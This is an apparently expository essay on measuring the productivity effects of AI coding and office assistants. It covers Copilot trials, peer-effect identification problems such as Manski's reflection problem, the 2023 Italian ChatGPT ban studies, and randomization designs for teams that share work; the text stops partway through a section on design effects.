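In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) used the number of pull requests that developers completed each week, which is closer to a measure of output than time spent on email. They analysed trials of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies had run these trials to decide how widely to adopt the tool, which at that time mostly suggested the next piece of code as a developer typed.

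| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers analysed | 1,521 | 316 | 3,030 |
| Unit of randomization | Person or team | Person | Team |
| Period of unequal access | September 2022 to April 2023 | July to December 2023 | About six weeks in autumn 2023 |
| Change in adopters' pull requests | +27% | +18% | +54% |
| Standard error, percentage points | 13 | 19 | 43 |
| Weight in the combined estimate | 64% | 30% | 6% |

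The main result, which combines the three trials, is a 26% increase in completed pull requests among developers who adopted Copilot because of the trial. The standard error is 10.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. That is wide for a sample of 4,867 developers. The manufacturer employed 62% of them, but its trial contributes only 6% of the weight because all of its teams had access within six weeks.

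Low take-up explains much of the uncertainty. Two weeks after Microsoft emailed its treatment group about Copilot, only 8.5% had signed up. Two reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%, but by then developers in the comparison group were asking for Copilot too. In April, Microsoft ended the trial early and gave them access. The two groups therefore worked in nearly the same way for most of the trial.

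Cui and colleagues report the effects of offering the assistant in an appendix. Over the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the offer raised pull requests by 3.9%, with a standard error of 3.8, and raised adoption by an average of only about 18 percentage points. Dividing by 0.18 gives an effect on adopters of about 22%, but the standard error also rises to 22, so the larger estimate is no more certain. With Accenture included, the offer effect is 4.7% with a standard error of 3.6, which is compatible with no effect.

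The 26% estimate is more precise because it gives more weight to weeks when the groups' adoption differed most, such as those in March 2023. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, since a week when hardly anyone has adopted Copilot provides little information about its effect. But if the benefit changes over time, because people learn or the tool improves, the estimate mostly describes the weeks with the most weight.

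A developer counts as an adopter from their first use of Copilot, even if they later stop using it. This broad definition largely avoids the threshold problem in the office trial. Randomizing by team creates a different problem, because a developer who never opens Copilot may still copy a teammate's AI-written code or spend longer reviewing it. The calculation attributes any such effect to the adopters, so the estimates from Microsoft and the manufacturer may include an unknown amount of spillover.

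Accenture began a fourth trial in April 2023 but abandoned it after layoffs removed 42% of the participants. Among those who remained, the estimated effect on pull requests was −39%, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this trial lowers the combined estimate from 26% to 21%. Cui and colleagues (*Management Science*) left it out of the main result because nobody had recorded when its comparison group started using Copilot.

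The three trials are reasonable evidence that the Copilot of 2022 and 2023 helped the developers who took it up. They are weak evidence about the size of the benefit, and even weaker evidence about developers who ignored every email. Cui and colleagues point out that junior developers may gain more from Copilot and also be more likely to read the emails, in which case the 26% estimate would be too high for the whole workforce.

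### What "without AI" means by late 2026

Contamination is the use of the assistant, or a similar one, by people assigned to work without it. At Microsoft, only ten developers in the comparison group adopted GitHub Copilot before April 2023. But OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, three months into the trial, and the weeks that count most toward the 26% estimate came after that. Some developers in the comparison group may have used ChatGPT for coding during those weeks, and the usage records wouldn't show it because they covered only Copilot.

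*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* reports that the office trial began almost a year after ChatGPT's release and that most of its workers could use such tools. The trial therefore measured the value of AI built into Outlook, Teams and Word for people who may already have been using a separate chatbot. A firm considering Copilot licences needs to know that value, but it isn't the total benefit of AI to office workers.

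Unrecorded use of other assistants can greatly shrink an estimate. In a hypothetical firm, any assistant saves its user 2 hours a week, and 80% of people with a licence use theirs. The researchers record only use of the licensed product, so they divide the effect of offering a licence by 0.8 regardless of how many people in the comparison group use other assistants.

| Comparison group using another assistant | Offer effect, hours saved | Researchers' estimate for users, hours saved |
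|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the assistant is just as useful but appears to save a quarter as much time. Researchers who recorded every assistant in both groups would divide by the true gap, 80% − 60% = 20 points, and recover the 2 hours. But because the gap is so small, they would need a very large trial to estimate that saving with any precision.

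The last row is closer to present conditions than the first. Dillon and colleagues cite a survey in which 24% of American workers used generative AI at work by August 2024. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies, reports that about half of American workers said they used AI in January 2026. The rise is approximate because the two surveys may not have asked the same question.

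As people in comparison groups adopt better tools, measured uplift can fall while AI improves. If an analyst writes 10 reports a month unaided, 12 with last year's assistant and 15 with this year's, the new assistant's uplift is 50% against no AI and 25% against last year's tool. If some analysts in the comparison group have no AI and others have last year's tool, the trial will measure an uplift between 25% and 50%, depending on how many have the older tool. Results from 2023 and 2026 can therefore differ even if the researchers asked the same question.

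Researchers could instead forbid the comparison group to use any AI. METR found that a ban drives away keen users. It also creates a different condition from the early Microsoft trial, where most developers had never worked with an AI assistant. A developer who loses one in late 2026 may have spent two years arranging projects around it and may be out of practice at working without one. The ban therefore measures how much that developer's performance drops when AI is taken away, which may be more than it rose when they adopted it.

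## Do colleagues influence each other, or only resemble each other?

Company records tend to show that people whose colleagues use AI also use it themselves. Colleagues may be influencing each other, in which case one extra licence can change how several people work. But they may only resemble each other, perhaps because the firm gave a whole team work that suits AI. In that case, the records are no evidence that the licence would affect anyone but its holder.

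### Three reasons teammates behave alike

Suppose every engineer on a team uses a coding agent. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, distinguished three kinds of explanation for patterns like this. One is that the engineers are influenced by their teammates' use of the agent, which Manski calls an endogenous effect.

People may instead be influenced by what their teammates are like. Experienced engineers may explain to a newcomer how to break a job into pieces that an agent can handle, even if they never use the agent themselves. This is an exogenous effect, or a contextual effect in sociology. Manski's 1991 working paper gives the example of a teenager deciding whether to leave school. The effect is endogenous if the decision depends on how many schoolmates drop out, and exogenous if it depends on how rich those schoolmates' families are.

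Colleagues may also use the agent similarly without influencing each other. Their team may have a codebase that suits the agent or a manager who told everyone to try it, or it may have attracted people who like new tools.

Paying one engineer to try the agent will persuade colleagues to use it only if engineers are influenced by what their colleagues do. If they are influenced by their colleagues' traits instead, training is a better use of the money. If team members behave alike only because they share a codebase that suits the agent, neither paying one engineer nor training one will affect the others.

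### Why team averages can't separate behaviour from traits

Economists usually write the problem as the linear-in-means model, in which a person's behaviour depends on averages across the group:

y = α + β·ȳ + γ·x + δ·x̄ + u + e

Let y be the number of days a week an engineer uses the agent, and let x be 1 for engineers trained to use it and 0 for the rest. A bar over a variable marks its team average. β is influence through behaviour (the team's average use), δ is influence through traits (the team's average training), and γ is the effect of an engineer's own training. The term u covers whatever the whole team shares, and e covers whatever is specific to the engineer.

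The difficulty is that ȳ is just the average of y over the same people. In a large team the individual peculiarities cancel out, so averaging the equation gives

ȳ = α + β·ȳ + (γ + δ)·x̄ + u, and therefore ȳ = [α + (γ + δ)·x̄ + u] ÷ (1 − β)

Putting this back into the first equation removes ȳ altogether:

y = α/(1 − β) + γ·x + [(βγ + δ)/(1 − β)]·x̄ + u/(1 − β) + e

A researcher can estimate γ and the coefficient on x̄, but that coefficient depends on two unknowns, β and δ, and many pairs of values would produce the same coefficient. Suppose that training raises an engineer's own use by one day a week (γ = 1) and that the coefficient on x̄ is 0.5. The last column below shows what would happen if a bonus directly led everyone to use the agent for one more day.

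| Influence through behaviour, β | Influence through traits, δ | Coefficient on x̄ | Total rise in use after the bonus, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The bonus has a 50% larger effect in the first row than in the last, but the data can't show which row is correct, a difficulty known as the reflection problem.

The coefficient shows that some kind of influence exists, provided that u is unrelated to training. That conclusion fails if the firm trained the teams whose work suited the agent best. Manski adds that researchers must know in advance which group matters to each person, because they can't infer it from data on behaviour alone.

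### Correlations that come from arithmetic

Regressing individual output on the team's average output is worse still. *The perils of peer effects* (Angrist, 2014) shows that the coefficient is always exactly 1, whether or not colleagues influence each other, because the average consists of those same individual outputs.

Leaving each person out of their own average avoids the tautology, but the coefficient then measures how much teammates have in common for any reason. In teams of two it equals

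shared variation ÷ (shared variation + individual variation)

If differences in codebase difficulty between teams account for a quarter of the variation in engineers' output, regressing one engineer's output on a teammate's gives a coefficient of 0.25 even if teammates don't influence each other. Angrist recalls a well-known study suggesting that obesity spreads between friends. Other researchers then found strong correlations between friends in acne, headaches and height, although friends can't affect each other's height.

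Measurement error can also look like influence. In American census data, Angrist finds that men earn about 2.9% more for each extra year of average schooling in their state, holding their own schooling constant. When he adds random errors to the men's own recorded schooling, the apparent benefit of living among educated people rises to 4.6%. The errors largely cancel out in the state average, so the average picks up some of the effect of each man's own schooling.

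Usage logs can also mislead researchers about peer influence. The number of days someone opened an assistant is a crude measure of how well they use it, and the team's average may be a better guide to a member's skill than the member's own log. If so, the team's average use would predict a member's output even without any spillover between colleagues.

### Microsoft's rollout of coding agents

In early 2026, Microsoft's engineers began widely using two command-line coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, which take requests typed into a text window. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of engineers from January 5 to April 29.

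A study of Copilot CLI adoption modelled the weekly odds that an engineer who had never used the tool would start. The model includes each engineer's seniority, tenure, earlier output and earlier use of Copilot in a code editor, along with the share of their colleagues who had used Copilot CLI in the previous 14 days. These colleagues include "skip-level peers", who share a manager's manager, and "reviewer peers", who had exchanged at least three code reviews with the engineer.

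| Who had recently used Copilot CLI | Change in the odds of first use, compared with none |
|---|---|
| A quarter or more of skip-level peers | +216% |
| The direct manager | +82% |
| A quarter or more of reviewer peers | +54% |

These are changes in odds. If an engineer had a 2% chance of starting in a given week, a 216% increase in the odds would raise that chance to about 6%.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues say they can't separate peer influence from the tendency of similar engineers to cluster together, though they still advise organizations to make tool use visible among peers. Henley (2026), in *You probably use AI because your colleagues use AI*, interprets the table as peer influence, writing that his coworkers' "AI habits are contagious".

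Their design rules out some other explanations. It counts only an engineer's first use of the agent and colleagues' use before that, which removes feedback from the engineer to those colleagues, since someone who has never opened the agent can't have led others to it by example. Like Heilman and colleagues' model, theirs has a separate baseline for each week, which accounts for company-wide news such as the general release of Copilot CLI on February 25. A separate baseline for each broad division removes lasting differences between divisions, such as how keen their leaders are on AI.

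But neither control accounts for short-lived events within a single division, such as a demonstration that one division held in March. If a senior manager tells everyone on Monday to try the agent, some will try it that week and others the next, and the model will link the later users to the earlier ones, although the manager prompted both groups.

The pattern in the table gives some reason to suspect this. Engineers probably see more of how their reviewers work than of how someone two teams away works, yet the skip-level association is much stronger. Shared instructions or shared projects would explain that more easily than imitation would. A useful check, like the one on height, would be to test whether colleagues' use in March predicts how much an engineer produced the previous autumn. Use in March couldn't have affected output in autumn, so a strong association would point to resemblance.

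The effect on output raises the same problem. Murphy-Hill and colleagues took engineers who used either agent in the week of January 5 and predicted their later output from that of engineers who never used one. The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, they found no effect (−1.1%), which suggests that the two groups' output wasn't already diverging.

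That check can't detect a difference that began in the new year. An engineer who got busier in February and then tried an agent no longer counts as a never-user, so the comparison group may contain too many people whose work stayed flat. And if adopters cluster in teams, the comparison is between people who have both an agent and many colleagues with agents, and people who have neither. In the earlier notation, this difference is Y(1, high s) − Y(0, low s), which combines the direct effect with part of the spillover. For instance, quicker reviews by colleagues with agents would raise the 24% figure, because a pull request counts only once it is merged.

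### Assigning colleagues at random

The surest way to stop similar people from clustering is to assign their peers at random. In *Peer Effects with Random Assignment*, Sacerdote (2001) used housing forms from Dartmouth College. Staff there sorted first-year students' forms by sex and by answers to four questions, such as whether the student smoked, then shuffled each pile by hand. Among 1,589 students, roommates' entrance-test scores were unrelated, as expected under random assignment. The scores were clearly related in earlier years, when roommates were not randomly assigned.

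Sacerdote concluded that roommates affect each other's grades. In Angrist's reanalysis, a student's grade average was 0.11 points higher for each extra point in the roommate's average, but the roommate's test score from before college made no difference (−0.003, with a standard error of 0.010). Angrist attributes the link between grades to things the roommates shared after moving in. A noisy corridor, for example, would lower both students' grades. Random assignment removes sorting, but people who work or live together still share circumstances.

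Random grouping also creates a small bias, because nobody can be their own peer. Suppose four engineers with abilities 1, 2, 3 and 4 are paired at random. The strongest draws a partner from 1, 2 and 3, who average 2, while the weakest draws from 2, 3 and 4, who average 3. Strong people therefore get slightly weaker partners, which can hide real influence. Jonathan Guryan, Kory Kroft and Matthew Notowidigdo described this problem in a 2009 study of professional golfers, whom tournaments group at random. They corrected for it by controlling for the average ability of everyone else in the pool. They then found no sign that golfers play better beside better partners, and could rule out a gain of more than 0.043 strokes for each one-stroke improvement in partners' ability.

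The bias shrinks as the pool grows, but it can still matter in groups of ordinary size. Angrist reanalysed data on 2,190 Kenyan pupils whom researchers had randomly split into two classes within each school. The estimated effect of classmates' scores was 0.36 when pupils' own earlier scores were held constant, but only 0.09 without that control.

A firm could randomly assign new recruits to teams that differ in how much they use an AI assistant. Angrist advises keeping the people under study separate from the peers who might affect them, so the researchers should measure only the recruits. Even then, teams that use AI heavily may differ in other ways, and recruits would experience those differences too. The firm can avoid this problem by randomizing the share of each team that gets licences.

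Firms should be wary of rearranging teams on weaker evidence. At the United States Air Force Academy, researchers estimated that weaker students benefited from classmates with high verbal scores, then tested this by forming new squadrons based on the finding. Grades didn't improve overall, and the weaker students did slightly worse. The researchers attributed this to students splitting into cliques, while Angrist thinks the original estimates were probably spurious. A firm that spread its heaviest AI users across teams because of Microsoft's +216% figure would take a similar risk.

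### Changing shifts and colleagues of colleagues

Without randomization, ordinary changes in who works with whom can help show whether colleagues influence each other. In *Peers at Work*, Mas and Moretti (2009) studied cashiers at a large grocery chain, where scanners recorded each cashier's speed. Shifts kept changing, so each cashier worked beside many different groups of colleagues. They estimated each cashier's usual speed from all their shifts, then tested whether a cashier sped up when a fast colleague came on duty. In the working-paper version, colleagues who were 10% faster raised a cashier's speed by about 1.7%.

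Cashiers sped up when fast colleagues were facing them and could watch them work, but not when they could see fast colleagues who couldn't see them. A rush of customers would have sped up cashiers in both cases, so it is unlikely to explain the difference. According to a summary in *Wilson Quarterly* (2009), slow colleagues didn't slow fast ones down, so a better mix of people on each shift could have saved the chain about $2.5 million a year.

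Code review can also be one-way, as when Ana reviews Ben's code but Ben never reviews hers. If Ben starts using an agent and Ana's output falls, while the output of teammates who don't review Ben's code stays the same, extra reviewing is a more likely cause than a deadline that hit the whole team. A firm whose engineers rotate between projects could track the same engineer's output as they start and stop reviewing an agent user's code.

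Another approach uses the fact that people's circles of colleagues only partly overlap. Suppose Ana works with Ben and Ben works with Chloe, but Ana and Chloe never meet. Chloe's training can affect Ana's use of an agent only by changing what Ben does. With Ana's and Ben's own training held constant,

β = effect of Chloe's training on Ana's use ÷ effect of Chloe's training on Ben's use

If Chloe's training raises Ben's use by half a day a week and Ana's by a tenth of a day, β is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. This method can separate influence from resemblance, which was impossible in the linear-in-means model where everyone had the same peers. Yann Bramoullé, Habiba Djebbari and Bernard Fortin showed in 2009 when the method works and applied it to American secondary-school pupils. When friends' participation in clubs and other recreation rose by one point on the study's scale, a pupil's own participation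 rose by nearly half a point.

Angrist objects that the same equation can hold when nobody influences anybody, because friends are alike in ways the data don't record. In his example, though, a friend's traits have no effect on anyone else's behaviour, so Chloe's training wouldn't change Ben's use and the formula would divide zero by zero, which a careful researcher should notice. The problem is more dangerous in AI studies if the same enthusiastic director sent Chloe for training and urged Ana to use the agent, because the formula would then attribute the director's influence on Ana to Ben. Microsoft's review records could supply the network, but the method would still require that people received training or access for reasons unrelated to their work.

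### When a colleague or a chatbot suddenly disappears

The sudden loss of a colleague can show what they contributed to the people around them. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang followed the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. The collaborators' quality-adjusted publication output fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover. The collaborators had no control over when the deaths happened, and the researchers measured their output rather than the star's, as Angrist recommends.

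Fabian Waldinger used the Nazi government's dismissal of professors in 1933 to test whether academics influence the people they work with. His 2010 study found that doctoral students in mathematics did worse when their departments lost professors. He estimated that a one-standard-deviation improvement in faculty quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points. In a 2012 study of physicists, chemists and mathematicians, he found no effect on the productivity of the professors who stayed. A study of colleagues alone would have missed the harm to students, so researchers studying AI also have to decide whose work to measure.

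The AI counterpart of a colleague's departure is an outage, a ban or the withdrawal of licences. In the best-known case, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and access returned on April 28. Two research teams compared the change in Italian developers' public activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with the change in nearby countries.

| | Bonabi and colleagues | Kreitmeir and Raschky |
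|---|---|---|
| Users | 88,022 | Over 36,000 |
| Comparison countries | France, Portugal | Austria, France, Spain |
| Period after the ban | Four weeks of ban, four weeks of restored access | Four working days |
| Overall output during the ban | −6.4% | No clear change |
| Less experienced users | −15.2% | Slightly more output |

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, suggest that four days is too short to reveal the effects of losing ChatGPT, but the largest fall in their weekly estimates, about 8%, came in the first week. They counted how much developers did, while Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, mostly recorded whether a developer did anything on a given day. Kreitmeir and Raschky report a similar pattern with counts, so this difference doesn't resolve the disagreement between the papers either. They had also changed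 their measure of output since their first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which focused on software releases and found a brief drop.

The two teams even disagree about which tools Italians could use instead. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard remained available, but Bonabi and colleagues give release dates showing that neither had launched in Europe. GitHub Copilot was certainly available, and searches for ways around the block jumped. The two studies also find opposite effects on beginners, so the ban is weak evidence about how much ChatGPT helped, even in 2023.

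Bonabi and colleagues' study of a ChatGPT ban provides even less evidence about whether colleagues influence each other. They counted code reviews, problem reports and discussions as knowledge sharing, which barely changed during the ban and then rose to 9.6% above its earlier level once access returned. They suggest that ChatGPT freed up time for helping others. But ChatGPT was also available before the ban, so its return alone doesn't explain why sharing exceeded the old level. Developers may have been catching up on postponed reviews, or the rise may be partly chance, since only one of the four weeks shows a clear increase.

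Software projects also cross borders, so the ban may have affected the French developers who served as the comparison group. If an Italian developer slowed down, a French teammate may have taken over some of the work or been left waiting for it. This could bias either study's estimate in either direction. Researchers could make better use of the ban by comparing French developers who had many Italian teammates with French developers who had none, a design closer to the studies of dead scientists. Both groups kept ChatGPT, so a difference that emerged during the ban would be good evidence of a spillover from teammates' access.

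Microsoft created a similar opportunity in 2026. Soon after April 29, it announced that most engineers would lose Claude Code in about a month and should move to Copilot CLI. Researchers could study engineers who had never used Claude Code but whose reviewers lost it. Such a study would measure the effect of colleagues switching agents rather than going without one, because the reviewers had a replacement and time to prepare.

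### Where an assistant is unlike a colleague

The grocery study worked because a fast cashier was on some shifts and not others. An AI assistant can reach every team in a company on the same day, and so can an outage or a new version. Teams still differ in how much their members use the assistant, but members choose that themselves, which brings back sorting. A ban in one country or a staggered rollout restores some of the contrast between teams with and without the assistant, but only if its timing is unrelated to the teams' work.

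Researchers can also estimate a cashier's usual speed on one shift and apply it to another. An assistant has no such fixed level, because how much it helps depends on who is using it and for what. The same assistant may save an experienced engineer an hour but delay a beginner by an afternoon. A team may gain a lot from it because its members are good at checking its work, so an estimate of the assistant's contribution to that team may not apply to another.

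Taking an assistant away also disrupts habits, as it does in trials that forbid AI. In the study by Bonabi and colleagues, beginners hadn't fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. Losing a colleague is disruptive too, but Azoulay and his coauthors could follow collaborators for years and see that the decline lasted. An AI outage ends within hours or days, often before anyone has adjusted. Researchers can use outages to test what people have learned from an assistant, as they did at one customer-support company, but not how well a team would manage after adjusting to work without it.

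## How should a trial be randomized when colleagues share work?

A firm that controls its own AI licences can randomize access to the assistant, so it can learn how one colleague's access affects the others without waiting for an outage or a ban. It can randomize by task, by person or by whole team, and the choice determines which effects the trial can measure.

### An invented trial with three kinds of team

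A hypothetical firm has experts who work in teams of four. It randomly assigns each team to have AI for none, two, or all four of its members. The table shows average monthly output per person, in points.

| Team | Users | Non-users | Whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 10 | 10 |
| Half-equipped | 13 | 9 | 11 |
| Fully equipped | 12 | – | 12 |

Equipping everyone with AI adds 2 points (12 − 10), but an analyst who sees only the half-equipped teams will report 4 (13 − 9). That estimate is too high because non-users in those teams produce 1 point less than people in teams with no AI, and users produce 1 point more than they do when all their colleagues have the assistant.

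One simple mechanism would produce all of these numbers. Suppose the assistant adds 3.5 points to its user's output, and checking the extra work reduces each of the three teammates' output by 0.5. In a half-equipped team, a user gains 3.5 and loses 0.5 checking the other user's extra work, which gives 13. A non-user loses 1 checking the extra work of both users, which gives 9. In a fully equipped team, everyone gains 3.5 and loses 1.5, which gives 12.

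The direct effect is therefore 3.5, and the 4-point gap is slightly too large even as an estimate of that effect. Nobody checks their own work. A non-user therefore has two users among three teammates, while a user has only one, so the analyst has compared Y(1, ⅓) with Y(0, ⅔) instead of holding colleagues' access fixed. The error shrinks as teams get bigger.

*Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) calls effects "diversionary" when users gain partly at non-users' expense. It gives the example of a grant-writing workshop when the pool of money is fixed. People who attend win more grants and their colleagues win fewer, so comparing the two groups shows a benefit even though the total hasn't changed.

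### What each design measures

METR's developer trials randomized tasks. If everyone in a team uses AI on a random half of their tasks, the extra time spent checking colleagues' AI-assisted work slows down both halves, so comparing them doesn't measure it. Such a trial measures the direct effect of AI on a task, given how much AI the team is using, but not the spillover or whole-team effect.

Randomizing people within teams has the same limitation. Some people may by chance have more colleagues with AI access than others do, but this variation is usually too small to be informative, as in the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial.

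Randomizing whole teams measures the whole-team effect, here 2 points, but the firm couldn't tell whether the assistant adds 3.5 points for its user and takes 1.5 from colleagues, or adds 2 and doesn't affect colleagues. In the first case, the firm might gain more by making checking quicker than by buying a better assistant. Castro registered a trial of this kind at a Ugandan commercial bank, where only some branches get an AI tool (*Generative AI and the Social Fabric of Organizations*).

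To separate the effects, a trial can randomize twice. It first randomly sets the share of each team that gets the assistant, then randomly picks which members get it. Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran worked out the theory of these two-stage trials in 2008, and economists now call them saturation designs. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* used this design in Honduras, assigning each village a "dosage" and then choosing households within it.

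| What the firm randomizes | Direct effect | Spillover effect | Whole-team effect | Estimates in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Yes, per task | No | No | 3.5 |
| People, in half-equipped teams | Roughly | No | No | 4 |
| Whole teams | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| Teams (none or half), then people | Roughly | On non-users | No | 4 and −1 |
| Teams (none, half or all), then people | Roughly | On non-users and users | Yes | 4, −1 and 2 |

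The fourth design needs the fewest resources to find out whether non-users are losing out. But the firm has to guess what would happen if everyone had the assistant. The half-equipped teams average 1 point more than the teams without AI. Doubling that gives the right answer only because, in this example, each licence has the same effect however many the team already has.

Even the last design doesn't directly measure D(0), the effect of a team's first licence. Measuring it would require some teams with exactly one user. Betsy Sinclair, Margaret McConnell and Donald Green included groups with a single treated household in a 2012 political science experiment.

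The share of trial participants who are treated can also differ from the share of the whole group. Baird and colleagues cite a study that sampled every fourth household in a neighbourhood and offered treatment to 80% of those, so only 20% of the neighbourhood was treated. An AI trial that recruits five volunteers from a team of twenty and gives four of them the assistant has the same problem. It may find no spillover because few people in the team have the assistant.

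### Does AI give colleagues more to check?

Many software developers report that AI has added to the work of reviewing code. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed another 2,590 in July and August 2026. Reviewers described larger and more numerous pull requests, some from authors who took too little responsibility for the code. Of the 322 people asked how their reviewing had changed, 56% said they now put more effort into checking that a change addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed. Developers who used AI to help them review didn't report less difficulty keeping up. At another company, review load rose alongside a mandate to double output using AI.

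This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but not of how large it is. Newman and colleagues didn't randomize access to AI. Only 9% of the people they emailed responded, and overburdened reviewers may have been especially keen to answer.

Two studies of open-source projects measured activity instead of opinions, but neither was randomized. One, by Xu and colleagues, compared programming languages and found that core developers reviewed more code and made fewer commits after Copilot's preview. Pull requests also needed 2.4% more follow-up commits to meet a project's standards, even after adjusting for the number of pull requests.

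The extra reviewing probably doesn't explain the whole fall in commits. Xu and colleagues calculate that each core developer reviewed about 10 more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits. These developers had been making about six commits for every pull request they submitted, so each extra review would have had to displace nearly three pull requests' worth of their own work.

Other explanations are possible. Core developers' pull requests didn't clearly fall relative to other contributors', so some core developers may just have been making fewer, larger commits. Xu and colleagues also defined core developers as the quarter who had made the most commits before the preview. People who have an unusually busy year tend to slow down afterwards, and the main model of individual activity doesn't remove this effect by including a separate trend for core developers in the comparison languages.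 The evidence on reviewing is also weak, since the difference between core and other developers is significant only at the 10% level.

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024) used GitHub's own records of Copilot use to compare 4,491 projects whose developers used it with 3,146 whose developers didn't, during 2021 and 2022. They used the projects without Copilot to predict what each Copilot project would have done without it. The Copilot projects merged 5.9% more pull requests than predicted, but their average pull request took 8% longer to merge and attracted 6.5% more comments. The number merged within three days still rose by 4.1%, so the delays only partly offset the gain.

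Song and colleagues also found that core developers' share of merged pull requests rose by about 5 percentage points, from an average of 83%. This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, although they counted commits rather than merged pull requests. Both studies found that core developers did more reviewing.

A project counted as using Copilot from the first month any of its developers used it. The estimates therefore resemble a comparison of partly equipped teams with teams that have no AI, but the developers chose when to start. If they tended to adopt Copilot when a project was getting busier, that could partly explain both the extra pull requests and the longer waits.

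### Do AI users consult their colleagues more or less?

AI might also change how often colleagues help each other. Researchers at the business school INSEAD tested this in a randomized field experiment with 316 employees of a European technology services firm. Some got an assistant customized with the firm's knowledge, while others worked as usual. After three months, the users were more central in the firm's collaboration and knowledge-sharing networks, with more connections and more frequent exchanges. Technical support specialists had a larger gain than sales staff as sources of knowledge, but sales staff had a larger gain in completed projects.

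It is unclear whether *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks* randomized whole teams or individuals. According to its summary, the study randomly assigned 42 teams. A revised version, *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, refers to assigning "members of 42 teams", which could mean either.

This matters because a connection involves two people. If the researchers randomized individuals, employees may have started taking their questions to an AI user instead of a non-user. Each switch would give the user one more connection and the non-user one fewer, widening the gap between them by two without any increase in knowledge sharing. Randomizing whole teams would reduce this problem but not eliminate it, since employees can switch to someone on another team. A rise in the total number of connections would be the best evidence of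 a real increase.

The results of *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) appear to point the other way. In the study, 248 American knowledge workers each read roughly ten workplace scenarios, most of which involved using AI for a task, and rated whether they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback. On a five-point scale, their intention to seek help was 0.24 points lower in the scenarios with AI, and 0.41 points lower when the task was brainstorming. It was also 0.31 points lower when the AI use was private than when colleagues could see it.

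Chow and colleagues randomized which scenarios people read, not whether they had AI at work. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour because asking an imaginary colleague takes no effort. In a real office, people may decide not to ask because a colleague looks busy, or ask after all because the AI's answer turned out to be wrong. The scenarios without AI were also shorter and simpler, which could have affected the ratings. The study excluded people who rarely used AI or distrusted it.

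The INSEAD experiment is better evidence of what people do, since its participants had worked with the assistant for three months. But both findings could be true, because an AI user may need less help while becoming more useful to others. Asking for less help isn't necessarily bad for colleagues either, since they get fewer interruptions.

Colleagues can affect each other even when they don't check each other's work or answer questions. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) models a team whose members work in sequence, each seeing whether the previous person made an effort. People work hard partly because slacking would lead those after them to slack too. If an AI that never slacks might replace the next person, that threat weakens, and the employer has to pay more to keep everyone working. The result is theoretical and concerns replacing people rather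 than assisting them, but it shows how AI could change someone's behaviour even when it isn't used in their own job.

### When people belong to several teams

The designs above assume that each expert belongs to one team, but an engineer may spend Mondays with a team that has AI and Tuesdays with one that doesn't. In Song and colleagues' study, some developers contributed to both Copilot and comparison projects. As a check, the researchers removed these developers and got similar results. Removing them reduces the comparison group's exposure to AI, but it also discards the people most likely to carry an effect from one team to another.

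*Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) develops a way to keep such people in the analysis. The researcher first chooses an exposure mapping, a rule that sorts each person into one of a few conditions based on who has the assistant. The conditions could be that all of a person's teams have AI, only some do, or none do. Because the teams were assigned at random, the researcher can calculate each person's chance of ending up in each condition.

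Suppose that 80 experts belong to one team and 40 belong to two, and that each team has a 50% chance of getting AI.

| | All their teams have AI | Some do | None do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance for an expert in one team | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Chance for an expert in two teams | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Expected number of experts | 40 + 10 | 0 + 20 | 40 + 10 |

Experts in two teams make up a third of the workforce but only a fifth of those whose teams all have AI. To correct this, the analyst weights each expert by one divided by their chance of having AI in all their teams. The 40 experts in one team then count double, as 80, and the 10 in two teams count four times, as 40, which restores the original mix.

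The middle column contains only people in two teams, who may well be more senior. Comparing them with everyone in the last column would confuse the effect of AI with that of seniority, so the analyst should compare them only with the experts there who are also in two teams.

This mapping assumes that an expert's two teams are equally important, even if she spends 90% of her time in one of them. Hours worked together or code reviews exchanged might be a better basis, but the researcher should choose before seeing the results, because trying several mappings makes it easy to find an effect by chance. A firm can also avoid much of the problem by randomizing departments instead of teams, since fewer people work across departments, but it then has fewer units to randomize.

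### The cost in precision

Teammates tend to have similar output because they share projects, managers and deadlines. A second person from the same team therefore adds less information than a person from a different team. If teams have m members and the correlation between teammates' output is ρ, randomizing whole teams divides the effective sample size by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

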